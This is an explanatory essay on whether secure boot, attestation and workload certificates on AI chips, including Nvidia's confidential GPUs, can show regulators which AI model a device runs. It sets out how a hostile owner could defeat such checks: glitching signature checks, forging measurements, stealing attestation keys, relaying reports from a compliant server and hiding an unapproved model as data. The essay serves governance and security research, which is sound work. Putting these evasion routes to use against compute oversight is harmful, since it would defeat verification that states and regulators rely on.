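# Whether secure boot can certify which AI model a device runs, and what glitching attacks mean for compute governance

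## What secure boot, measured boot and attestation prove

In remote attestation, a device sends a signed report of the software it has started to a remote party, which checks it. Companies use this to keep tampered laptops off their networks and to decide whether a server in another firm's building may receive confidential data. Under some proposals for governing artificial intelligence, the chips that train and run AI models would send such reports to a regulator or a rival state, which could then check from afar whether the chips' owner was keeping to a rule. The party that checks the report is called the verifier, and the party whose device is checked, usually its owner or operator, is called the prover.

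Suppose the rule permits one model, M, which has passed a safety evaluation. The verifier then needs to know whether a device is running M. Engineers designed signed reports to show which programs a machine started with, but a model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces, which sit in files until a program loads them. Researchers with physical access have also defeated the start-up checks of several products by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply, and a report is no more reliable than the start-up process behind it.

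### Permitting code and recording it

When a processor powers on, it first runs its boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer fixes in silicon and no update can change. (*Open Profile for DICE*, a specification from Google's Pigweed project for embedded software, classes such code as hardware for this reason.) In a typical machine, the boot ROM loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. Each stage can check the next, but nothing earlier checks the boot ROM, so it and the hardware together form the root of trust, on which everything later relies.

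Secure boot uses this sequence to keep unapproved code out. The manufacturer signs each approved component with a secret key, and each stage holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The stage runs the next component if its signature is valid and otherwise stops the normal start-up. A remote verifier learns nothing from this process alone. Secure boot also accepts every version the manufacturer has ever signed, including flawed ones, unless the manufacturer has revoked them.

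Measured boot records what a machine starts, without blocking any of it. Each stage computes a cryptographic hash of the next component, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the component changes. The stage stores this hash, called the component's measurement, and then runs the component whether it is good or bad. A machine with measured boot will therefore start malware, but the record will show it afterwards. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) rates measured boot as much more comprehensive than secure boot, though the comparison is with the secure boot of Windows 8, in which the firmware simply verified the bootloader's signature. A machine can use both at once.

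### The update rule

The record needs a place that later software cannot rewrite. On most business PCs that place is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip whose specification comes from an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group. Osborn and Challener give the reason for a separate chip: malware that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can just disable it, so software cannot reliably verify itself. The TPM has special registers that no program can set directly. A program can only send the chip a hash, and the chip then applies one rule:

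new value = H(old value || hash of next component)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. Each new value depends on the old one, so a single fixed-size register can summarise a boot sequence of any length.

In this example, a machine has four components to record: firmware, a bootloader, a kernel and a program that runs AI models. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so the example uses a toy rule to update the register: multiply the old value by 3, add the component's hash and keep the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the boot ROM makes the first measurement.

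| Component | Hash | Register | Hash, if someone alters the bootloader | Register, if someone alters the bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 47 | 83 | 48 | 84 |
| Kernel | 85 | 34 | 85 | 37 |
| Model-running program | 31 | 33 | 31 | 42 |

The kernel and the program are identical in both cases, but the register ends at 42 instead of 33 because the change at the second step carries through to the end. Order also matters, since swapping the last two of the original four components gives 25.

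Under the toy rule, an attacker who had altered the bootloader could hide the change with a doctored kernel whose hash was 82, which would bring the register back to 34 and the final value back to 33. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a kernel. But hash functions can weaken as people discover better attacks. The designers of SHA-1, which the older TPM 1.2 uses, intended that finding any two inputs with the same hash would take about 2^80 evaluations. By 2013, Osborn and Challener put the estimate at around 2^61.5. Finding a kernel with a specific hash is harder than finding any two matching inputs. The TPM 2.0 specification allows other hash functions.

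### From a random number to a verdict

A remote verifier can't trust an unsigned register value, because the prover could send any number. The verifier therefore starts by sending the device a nonce, a fresh random number, which software on the device passes to the TPM. The TPM hashes the nonce together with the register values and signs the result with its attestation key, a secret key that belongs to that one chip. The device then sends the signed report back to the verifier.

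The verifier then checks that the signature is valid and that the maker's certificate links the key to a genuine chip. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, because otherwise the prover could be replaying an old report. Finally, it checks that the register matches the reference value, which is the measurement it expects if the approved software is running (33 in the example). A machine that reports 42 fails, and the verifier can then go through a log of the individual measurements to find the component responsible.

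*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, describes this exchange in general terms and separates the roles in it. Someone, typically the manufacturer, endorses the device's ability to measure and sign. Someone supplies the reference values. The verifier appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" acts on the verdict, for example by letting a laptop onto a network. This arrangement is awkward for a treaty between rivals, because a state that checks another state's chips has to trust the company that made them and whoever supplied the reference values. An attacker who can alter those values can make any software pass.

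Smaller chips often have no TPM, and for them the consortium has a lighter design, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out how it works. At manufacture the chip receives a secret of its own. After each reset only the DICE engine can read that secret. The engine hashes the first piece of code that will run after it and combines the result with the secret:

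device identifier = H(device secret || H(first measured code))

It then shuts off access to the secret, erases any traces from memory, and passes the identifier to the code it measured. If malware has replaced that code, the formula produces a different identifier, and the malware never receives the old one. Keys derived from the identifier also change, so the device's identity depends partly on its software.

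In the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, each layer signs evidence about the next, and trust in any layer depends on all the layers before it. The DICE engine, beneath these layers, does not measure itself. If the manufacturer updates the engine, the identifier normally stays the same, so the 2024 specification says that users must inherently trust the update process. Earlier TPMs had a similar gap. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), their users could only assume that the chip's own firmware was the expected version, because they had no cryptographic way to check. The new specification provides a way, but the check must be done by something beneath the TPM's firmware. According to the 2026 draft, the chain of trust ultimately rests on design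 reviews, audits of manufacturing and physical security.

### What the weights have to do with it

Even if all of this works perfectly, an ordinary boot chain does not include the AI model. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* describes attestation as a process for determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and is running known software without unauthorised modifications. That description does not mention the model.

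The fourth component of the example machine is a program that runs whichever model the operator chooses. Suppose the operator loads M on Monday and a different model, N, which has passed no evaluation, on Tuesday. On both days the register ends at 33, the signature is valid, and the reference value matches, even though nobody has attacked the machine. The weights are data that the program read from a disk, perhaps hours or weeks after the machine started, and no step of the boot sequence hashed them. Even a perfect boot chain therefore cannot show which model is running unless later software also measures the weights. Birkholz and colleagues allow for such extensions. In their layered example, the boot ROM measures a bootloader and the bootloader measures a kernel, and they note that the kernel could then measure an application.

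One of their use cases applies attestation to machine learning, but its purpose is to stop customers from copying a manufacturer's valuable model. The manufacturer sells devices that hold the model in encrypted form, and its server releases the key only after a protected part of the device has passed attestation. This gives some assurance that the model will run only inside approved software. A regulator would need assurance that the approved software will run only that model, which this scheme does not provide.

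### Glitching

The argument so far also assumes that a processor executes its instructions correctly. Glitching, also called fault injection, undermines that assumption. An attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power, clock (the signal that paces its operations) or electromagnetic surroundings so that the chip makes an error, such as skipping an instruction or reading a wrong value. Most such errors are useless to the attacker, and many just crash the device. But a signature check ends in a decision to run the next component or refuse it, and an error at that moment can make the chip run a component it should have refused.

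Susceptibility to glitching is a different kind of weakness from a bug. Osborn and Challener require write protection for the first code that runs, so that nobody can imitate the correct sequence of measurements. Write protection prevents changes to the stored program, but a glitch interferes with one execution and leaves the stored program unchanged, so a hash of it would still be correct. If the weakness is in the boot ROM, the manufacturer cannot repair chips already in the field by rewriting that code.

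Birkholz and colleagues name power-supply and clock glitching among the attacks that specialised hardware could guard against in a "highly protected" system. Their example at the other end of the scale is a Bluetooth speaker whose only real isolation may be a sturdy housing. A device anywhere on that scale can take part in attestation, so a verifier who learns that a chip "supports attestation" still has to find out how hard the chip is to attack.

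### Four ways a report can mislead

RFC 9334 does not specify a protocol, and its security section is in effect a list of requirements for anyone building one. Four failures matter most for establishing which model a device runs, and only two of them involve compromising the device.

An attacker who controls the earliest code can make it record false measurements. A TPM extends its registers with whatever hashes it receives and cannot inspect the components itself. In the example, an attacker who takes control at the boot ROM stage can start four altered components and send the TPM the numbers 12, 47, 85 and 31, so that the register ends at 33. If the attacker has only altered the bootloader on disk, unaltered firmware records 48 before that bootloader runs, and the bootloader cannot undo that measurement later. The attacker must therefore take control before the first accurate measurement,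 which makes the boot ROM and the code just after it attractive targets.

An attacker who steals the attestation key can forge a report without interfering with measurements. Reference values may well be public and the nonce arrives with the verifier's request, so the attacker can use the key to sign any combination of the two. The forgery passes every cryptographic check because it differs from a genuine report only in where it came from. The Trusted Computing Group similarly warns that a DICE device that leaks its identifier may be open to impersonation. If the factory generates keys outside the chips and copies them in, an attacker can also steal them from where they were generated. The verifier can stop accepting a stolen key only after finding out about the theft.

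The number of false reports an attacker can pass off with one stolen key depends on what the verifier checks. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a manufacturer's endorsement may establish only that a device is one of its products, while a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns. The same holds for AI chips. A verifier who checks only that a signature came from some genuine chip could accept reports for a whole warehouse of chips that were all signed with the same key. A verifier with a list of each registered chip's key would notice the repetition.

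A report can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. An operator can keep one compliant server, forward every nonce to it and return its answers on behalf of a server that is running something else. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the compliant server signs it promptly. Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be bound securely to the environment it describes, so that a verifier does not accept claims from a different and more trustworthy one. A common way to do this is for the measured software to generate a new encryption key and include the public half in the signed report. Anyone who then encrypts data to that key knows which software will receive it. This suits a customer who is about to send data, but it does much less for a regulator, who sends no work to the machine and wants to know what the servers beside it are doing.

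The fourth failure is staleness. The nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier asked, but the measurements may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that stores values measured at boot until it has a network connection and a nonce to sign them with. They also accept that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, and that a protocol can only narrow this gap. The gap may be wide for AI models, because a server can run for months without restarting, and swapping one model for another is routine and takes no special skill. Even where software has measured the weights, the measurement describes them only at the moment of loading. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft has a flag with which a device can declare that nothing measures a given piece of code once it is in memory. This is useful to a verifier, but changes to that code still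 go unmeasured.

### When the owner is the adversary

Attestation on PCs developed in a setting where the machine's owner and the verifier had the same interests. Osborn and Challener trace the TPM to the increasingly sophisticated malware of the late 1990s. In their network example, a company checks its own laptops for software modified by an intruder. The consortium behind the TPM wanted the chip to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so it probably wasn't designing against elaborate physical attacks.

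An intruder of that sort works through a network connection and has to find a flaw in the software, avoid the notice of the machine's administrators, and start again when they install a patch. An owner who wants to deceive a verifier faces none of these obstacles. The owner has the chip on a bench and controls its power and clock, so they can keep trying a glitch after a thousand failures and buy another chip if they ruin one. They can also decline updates that would fix a known weakness. Because the owner is the administrator, they choose which files the machine loads and which machine answers the verifier's messages, so they can relay a report or swap a model without breaking in.

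Birkholz and colleagues write that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust devices that others own, because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. In compute governance, the machines to be verified are in buildings that belong to the party under suspicion, so the verifier has reason to distrust them.

Designers do sometimes plan for a hostile owner. The same architecture lists mobile phones and login devices as cases where the owner must not be able to modify the measuring environment or extract its keys, and the manufacturer with the encrypted model is guarding against its own customers. Engineers have worked on this problem for years, but with AI the owner stands to gain more and can afford to spend more. Few phone owners have a reason to attack the key in their own phone, or a laboratory for doing so. A government with thousands of AI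 chips and a model it wants to hide could pay for the laboratory and use up a few dozen chips while its engineers learned how to attack the key.

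## Proposals to have AI chips certify their workloads

An ordinary boot report cannot distinguish M from N, because no step in the boot sequence reads the weights. Most proposals for AI chips to produce evidence for regulators take this limit into account. In these proposals, secure boot ensures that a chip runs particular system software (its firmware and operating system), and that software monitors the chip's jobs and signs a record of them. The signed record is called a workload certificate. A workload is any large job, such as training a model or answering users' questions with it.

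Governments might want certificates for several purposes, each with different technical requirements. If a company may deploy a model only after evaluators have tested it, a certificate has to tie the outputs that users receive to the weights that the evaluators tested. A limit on training is easier to verify in one respect, because the verifier need not know what the model was, but every chip that took part must have a reliable meter. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a US executive order that required developers to report any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Licensing requires even less, only a chip with an identity, a counter and a way to stop working when its licence runs out. In every case, an owner who gets other system software past secure boot can make the chip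 miscount, ignore its licence or sign a false record.

### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early, detailed design that covers only training. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip's work, copies whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and computes a hash of that part. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the copy would be made could swap in innocuous weights. The chip either stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

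Later the owner must produce the weights behind each hash, along with a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The owner and the verifier then check, by a procedure that keeps the data confidential, that training according to the transcript would have produced those weights. An authentic transcript shows the verifier how much computing the run used and what data went into it. This improves on a boot report because the chip measures the weights themselves while they are in use.

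The design still depends on secure boot. An owner could install firmware that doesn't log, so the chips must refuse unsigned firmware and the chipmakers must sign only firmware that logs. Chipmakers may already have signed versions without logging, which secure boot alone would accept, so Shavit adds protection against reverting to older versions. He also notes that an owner might put off the update until just before an inspection, in which case chips would have to attest earlier that they had installed it.

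Shavit assumes the prover is a "covert adversary", which will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. He includes government hacking groups with the resources to attack hardware and supply chains, and he does not claim that the chips would withstand their attacks. He concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine both a chip's attestation and its enforcement of signed firmware. To address this, he proposes inspecting a random sample of chips, reading their logs and looking for signs of tampering.

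The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot:

q = (chips in the illegal run / chips owned) × (1 − e^(−fT))

Here f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and T is the length of the period in days, so the second factor is the chance that a chip has logged at least once. If inspectors look at s chips, they miss every incriminating one with probability (1 − q)^s. To catch the owner with probability p they therefore need

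s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and the illegal run takes about 10^25 operations, which would occupy around 3,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used will have logged at least one during the run, so q, the share of the owner's chips that hold evidence, is about 3.6%. A 90% chance of detection then takes 63 inspections a month, or 756 a year, close to Shavit's figure of 771. This calculation applies to runs that exceed the limit by a factor of two, since snapshots taken before a run passes the limit aren't evidence of a violation. Smaller runs are much harder to catch, and for one the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the same owner would face about 24,300 inspections a year.

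All this assumes that inspectors can recognise a tampered chip. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways the owner would struggle to hide. That is plausible when an attacker grinds open the package, but less so for glitching, which may leave the chip unchanged. The visible evidence would then depend on how the attacker had to alter the surrounding circuit board.

The logs might not help either. If a glitch made a chip run firmware that doesn't log, the chip would hold no snapshots for that month, but with the settings above, one in twenty honest chips would also hold none. In a sample of 63, two or three cheating chips and about three honest ones would have empty logs. More frequent snapshots would make an empty log more suspicious, but would reduce performance somewhat.

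Even without tampering, Shavit's guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and he knows of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these jobs from training. Until someone finds one, he accepts that some chips must be exempt from logging.

### Licences for exported chips

In January 2024 two US research organisations took up the idea of governing AI through chips, with export controls as the main near-term use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a small security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. An owner could then no longer decline an update that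 fixed a known weakness.

For verification, the CNAS proposal relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Software inside the TEE would report facts such as how much computing a training run had used, without exposing the data.

CNAS is optimistic about how much of this already exists. It points out that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with many of the necessary features, that iPhones use such features to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses them to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. The iPhone is the better precedent because Google owns the chips it checks, so its experience is little evidence of how well the features would work against an owner who wants to cheat.

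The same report is more cautious about how well these mechanisms resist attack, acknowledging that makers of commercial versions do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It sorts the settings in which a mechanism might operate by how determined the attacker is, and O'Gara and colleagues quote its definitions. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, much like Shavit's prover. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out.

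CNAS proposes to start with firmware updates and then make the chips tamper-evident, so that physical interference leaves signs an inspector can find. That might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. It would do little to restrain an openly adversarial owner, so in that case CNAS would have to rely on the final stage, full tamper-proofing. The estimate was that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. The claim to withstand physical access therefore applies to chips that companies might build, not to those they were selling.

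Ten days later, RAND, a policy research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or beside an AI chip that reports on or restricts its use for governance purposes. According to its subtitle, the paper aimed to find technical solutions that could exempt certain chips from US export controls, so the main adversary is a buyer or reseller who evades export rules. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, says that Kulp and colleagues discuss two mechanisms for limiting how people use US-designed chips, and examine threats to the mechanisms, possible attacks and protective measures. They do not claim in the abstract that either mechanism would withstand an adversary who has physical possession of the chip.

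O'Gara and colleagues credit the RAND paper with two ideas: a "fixed set", in which chips communicate at high speed only within a preset group, and offline licensing. A licence is a small signed file that lets a chip do a certain amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops until it receives another. The chip holds the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify, so it can detect counterfeit licences. Each licence names one chip, which prevents sharing, and carries a number that must be higher than the last one used, which prevents reuse.

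O'Gara and colleagues describe licensing as closely related to secure boot, and it has similar weaknesses. An owner who can tamper with the meter, or with the circuit that slows the chip down, does not need to forge a licence.

### How a workload certificate would work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want states to be able to check each other's large-scale AI deployment as well as training, where "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Only one of their six layers of verification relies on features inside the AI chips; the others use separate devices or people, such as whistleblowers. They assume a state determined to conceal a violation, possibly with the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the users all helping it. They treat such collusion as part of the basic problem, whereas Shavit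 mentions collusion between chipmaker and owner as an additional challenge.

The on-chip layer needs secure boot that is at least tamper-evident against both digital and physical interference. If the vendor has made secure boot optional, switching it off also counts as tampering. The chip also needs a secret key that its owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who distrusts the vendor could take over software approval, with the vendor's old keys revoked. With these requirements met, the process would run as follows.

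1. When the owner loads a job onto a cluster of chips, it declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The owner has to load the code anyway, and that serves as the declaration of the code.
2. The system software checks the declaration against what the cluster actually does, by analysing the code and the data that moves through the machines. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results in an operation that involves the weights, so the declared weights ought to turn up there.
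3. The software checks that the model, data and code obey the rule, for instance by verifying the results of a safety evaluation.
4. The verifier establishes that it has received every certificate, including any that the owner would like to lose.

The approved system software signs with the chip's key. It can leave some of the checking to the verifier by signing a log, which the verifier tests later on computers both sides trust. Alternatively, the verifier can run its tests through confidential computing, which uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to hide the owner's model from the verifier and the verifier's test questions from the owner. The verifier might then learn only "pass" or "fail".

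Baker and colleagues suggest several ideas for the fourth step. A chip could keep a count of its certificates in secure storage and report it in a signed message that includes the verifier's nonce. If the owner hands over 40 certificates and the count is 41, one is missing. Certificates could also include the amount of computing each job used. If a verifier knows that an owner kept 1,000 chips busy for 30 days (720,000 chip-hours) and the certificates account for 600,000 chip-hours, the owner has to explain the other 120,000. Chips could also lose some of their functions if nobody confirmed receipt of their certificates in time, a form of offline licensing.

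In a cluster, an owner could also cheat by mixing chips that follow the protocol with doctored ones. The doctored chips could exchange data without logging it, or a doctored processor could send unlogged instructions to an unmodified chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require a certificate signed by the verifier from its neighbours before working with them. This helps only as long as the owner cannot extract a key from an unmodified chip and put it in a doctored one.

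Knowing which model is running depends on the second step, which has no general solution yet. An operator with permission to run M might want to run N instead. The operator could declare M's location in memory and load M there, but also load N labeled as ordinary data. The code would then use N to answer users while M did unneeded work to appear in use. Secure boot would have accepted only approved software, nobody would have stolen a key, and the signature would be valid, but the certificate would be wrong unless the system software detected that N was a model.

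For this sort of reason, Baker and colleagues warn that software cannot take a cluster's inputs and outputs at face value. They list as an open problem how trustworthy system software with access to the code and memory could find the model and the data even if the owner has tried to hide them. This problem would remain even if the chip's physical security were flawless. Simpler certificates exist, and Baker and colleagues cite an open-source tool as a limited version, but a tool that lets honest developers prove where a model came from need not catch someone trying to deceive it.

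### What remains unsolved on the chip

Baker and colleagues conclude that the on-chip layer "will likely be circumventable" until there is substantial progress on the problems they list, and they say the same of the layers that use separate devices. Besides a solution to the problem of disguised models, they want a way to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design, well-vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing, and leading AI chips that use those designs.

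Baker and colleagues base part of their case on the record of existing products. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel TPM that held a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. This count is ambiguous because companies that look harder find more vulnerabilities, but Baker and colleagues also doubt that companies look hard enough. The hardware security academics they interviewed said that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products.

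There is some evidence that boot protection can be made harder to break. Breaking an iPhone's boot protection was common in the early and middle 2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones whose software was several years out of date. Baker and colleagues also allow that existing on-chip mechanisms might turn out to be secure enough. But a state that relied on them would risk having to replace the chips if someone found a flaw in the hardware. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, according to one estimate the paper cites, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

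Because the rival state helps make the chips, it could also plant malicious firmware in the root of trust that hides its own presence. To find it, inspectors might have to strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan them under an electron microscope, which destroys them. They would also need reference values that did not come from the suspected designer. Baker and colleagues suggest the two sides produce these values together by simulating a compliant start-up on a computer that keeps the owner's code private.

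In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available supply-chain countermeasures and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Even a perfect match between chip and design would not be enough to certify workloads, because the owner can still glitch the chip.

The software may be the easier part to secure. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. But Baker and colleagues note that some hypervisors, the programs that isolate different systems on one machine, have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert they interviewed thought one of these would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

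### How much tampering a chip must withstand

O'Gara and colleagues explain how secure a chip would need to be in a paper that resulted from an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. They call a chip tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if the cost deters only some of them. Under an agreement between states, the relevant attackers include national laboratories. O'Gara and colleagues also insist on unusually high reliability, because anyone who secretly evaded the rules might gain a large economic or military advantage. They present this as a research agenda and do not claim that any existing AI chip meets the standard.

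Ideally, each chip generates its own key pair, the private key never leaves the TEE, and a public registry lists the public key with the chip's owner so that a verifier can check reports against it. To protect against glitching, O'Gara and colleagues suggest filtering the power supply to the memory that holds keys and licences, and adding circuits that detect and respond to fault injection. The defences also have to work when the machine is unplugged, since an owner could otherwise cut the power and work on the chip for as long as they liked.

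It is uncertain whether engineers can protect an AI chip from physical tampering. Much of the research on tampering deals with smart cards and small controllers, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Any protective enclosure has to release that heat without giving an attacker access. A chip that wipes its keys when it suspects tampering must also have very few false alarms, because in a cluster of thousands of chips even rare ones would interrupt training.

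Most of these proposals would use TEEs, which chipmakers already sell to cloud companies, to produce their reports. O'Gara and colleagues judge that the physical security of current TEEs is not designed for operators whom the verifier distrusts, or for machines that nobody inspects. Inspections would make up for some of that weakness, but only if an attack left evidence. A detector that permanently recorded each attempted glitch would help, since an inspector could read the record even if the chip's package was intact.

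## Nvidia's confidential GPUs and what their signed reports cover

Some of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computing, sign reports about themselves. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. Its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system combines 72 GPUs in one rack, and Nvidia says it is in full production. These GPUs are probably the closest products on sale to the chips that Baker and colleagues would need for workload certificates.

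Nvidia's confidential computing feature exists to protect customers from cloud companies. A hospital that rents a GPU, for example, may not want the cloud company's staff to see its patients' records. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that protects the tenant's code and data from an attacker who controls the host machine, perhaps a malicious administrator. In compute governance, the tenant may be the cheater. An AI company that promised to run model M but loads model N into the protected environment is still using the product as Nvidia intended.

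Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. Its overview is a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together more from patents, talks and experiments on H100s, and extended the work in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

### From the fused key to the verdict

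During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique, secret device identity key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards. According to Nvidia's patents, only one security processor on the GPU can read it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start. A small processor boots from ROM and checks the signature on the first piece of updatable firmware, which then checks and loads the firmware that manages the GPU. Some boards have a separate security chip that also checks the small processor's firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU will therefore "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". This is true only if the hardware carries out every check correctly, and glitching can prevent that.

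The GPU derives its attestation key in much the same way as DICE. According to Gu and colleagues, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, and a chain of three more certificates connects the device's identity to Nvidia's root certificate. One of the three is called the "Model Certificate", but "model" here appears to mean the model of GPU rather than an AI model.

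The verifier is usually a program in the tenant's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. It collects the five certificates through the driver, the software that controls the GPU, but replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case the driver has been tampered with. It checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, then requests a report and checks its signature and nonce. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values and compares them with the report's measurements.

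Tenants can also leave this work to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, a cloud service that, according to Nvidia, checks the evidence and issues a signed token with the result. In that case Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key, supplies the reference values and checks the evidence. A government could run Nvidia's open-source verification software itself, but it would still need the reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds each version of its drivers and firmware. Because the firmware's source code is closed, the government could not confirm for itself that a matching hash belonged to harmless firmware.

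It is uncertain even which security processor signs the reports. According to Nvidia's patents, one processor does, but a 2023 Nvidia talk identified another. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to security, because a user has to trust both processors anyway. The uncertainty would matter more to a state that wanted to audit the design before relying on it.

Genuine GPUs can also fail attestation after a legitimate repair. Diagnostics that run before a GPU goes back to the manufacturer can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, which changes the GPU's measurements. Nvidia warned that older drivers did not recognise the new measurements, so some repaired Hopper GPUs failed attestation. A regulator would therefore need some way to investigate a failed report before treating it as a violation.

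### What the report contains

The signed report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that the company's verification software can conclude from such a report. The current version has six overall claims, including the pass or fail result, and 31 detailed ones, many of which record whether a particular certificate or file was valid. Set against the questions a regulator might ask, the list looks like this:

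| Question | What the GPU report provides |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | A certificate chain, the hardware model and a unique identifier |
| Is the GPU's firmware an approved version? | Version numbers and hashes to compare with reference values |
| Is secure boot on, and is debugging off? | One field for each |
| Is the report fresh? | The verifier's nonce |
| Is the driver on the host unmodified? | Only a version number |
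| Which program is using the GPU? | Nothing |
| Which weights are in its memory? | Nothing |
| How much computing has it done? | Nothing |
| Where is it? | Nothing |

One field is called "hwmodel", which again refers to the hardware. None of the claims identifies an AI model or includes a hash of its weights. On the same GPU, with the same firmware and settings, reports for M and N will differ only in details such as the nonce. Nvidia's reference values wouldn't help tell them apart either. A sample of the published list on an IETF wiki (the IETF is the standards body behind RFC 9334) has entries for GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches.

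The driver is a less obvious gap, because Nvidia publishes reference values labelled "driver". In the developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised that the GPU still passed attestation after they compiled and loaded a modified driver. Someone replied that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A version number in the report therefore doesn't show that the driver is unaltered. This matters because the driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU.

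Confidential mode also removes a possible source of evidence that a regulator might want. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, which engineers use to study how a program runs, because an outsider could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. An owner can also leave confidential mode off and use the GPU normally. Some rented GPUs do not offer attestation at all, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) notes that this is especially common with consumer and workstation cards.

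### What the CPU must vouch for

Evidence about the program has to come from the server's central processor (CPU). Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a CPU that can run a protected virtual machine, through either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The CPU encrypts that machine's memory so the host's administrators cannot read it. It can also sign its own report about the software inside. The protected machine holds the program, the driver and the weights until it sends work to the GPU over an encrypted channel.

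A verifier who wants to know whether a server is running M needs a GPU report showing a genuine chip with approved firmware, and a CPU report showing that the protected machine started with an approved program and an unmodified driver. The approved program must then hash the weights and either report the hash or refuse to load anything except M, because neither chip does this automatically. The verifier also has to know that the two reports came from the same server. Otherwise, an operator could pair a valid CPU report with a GPU in a different server.

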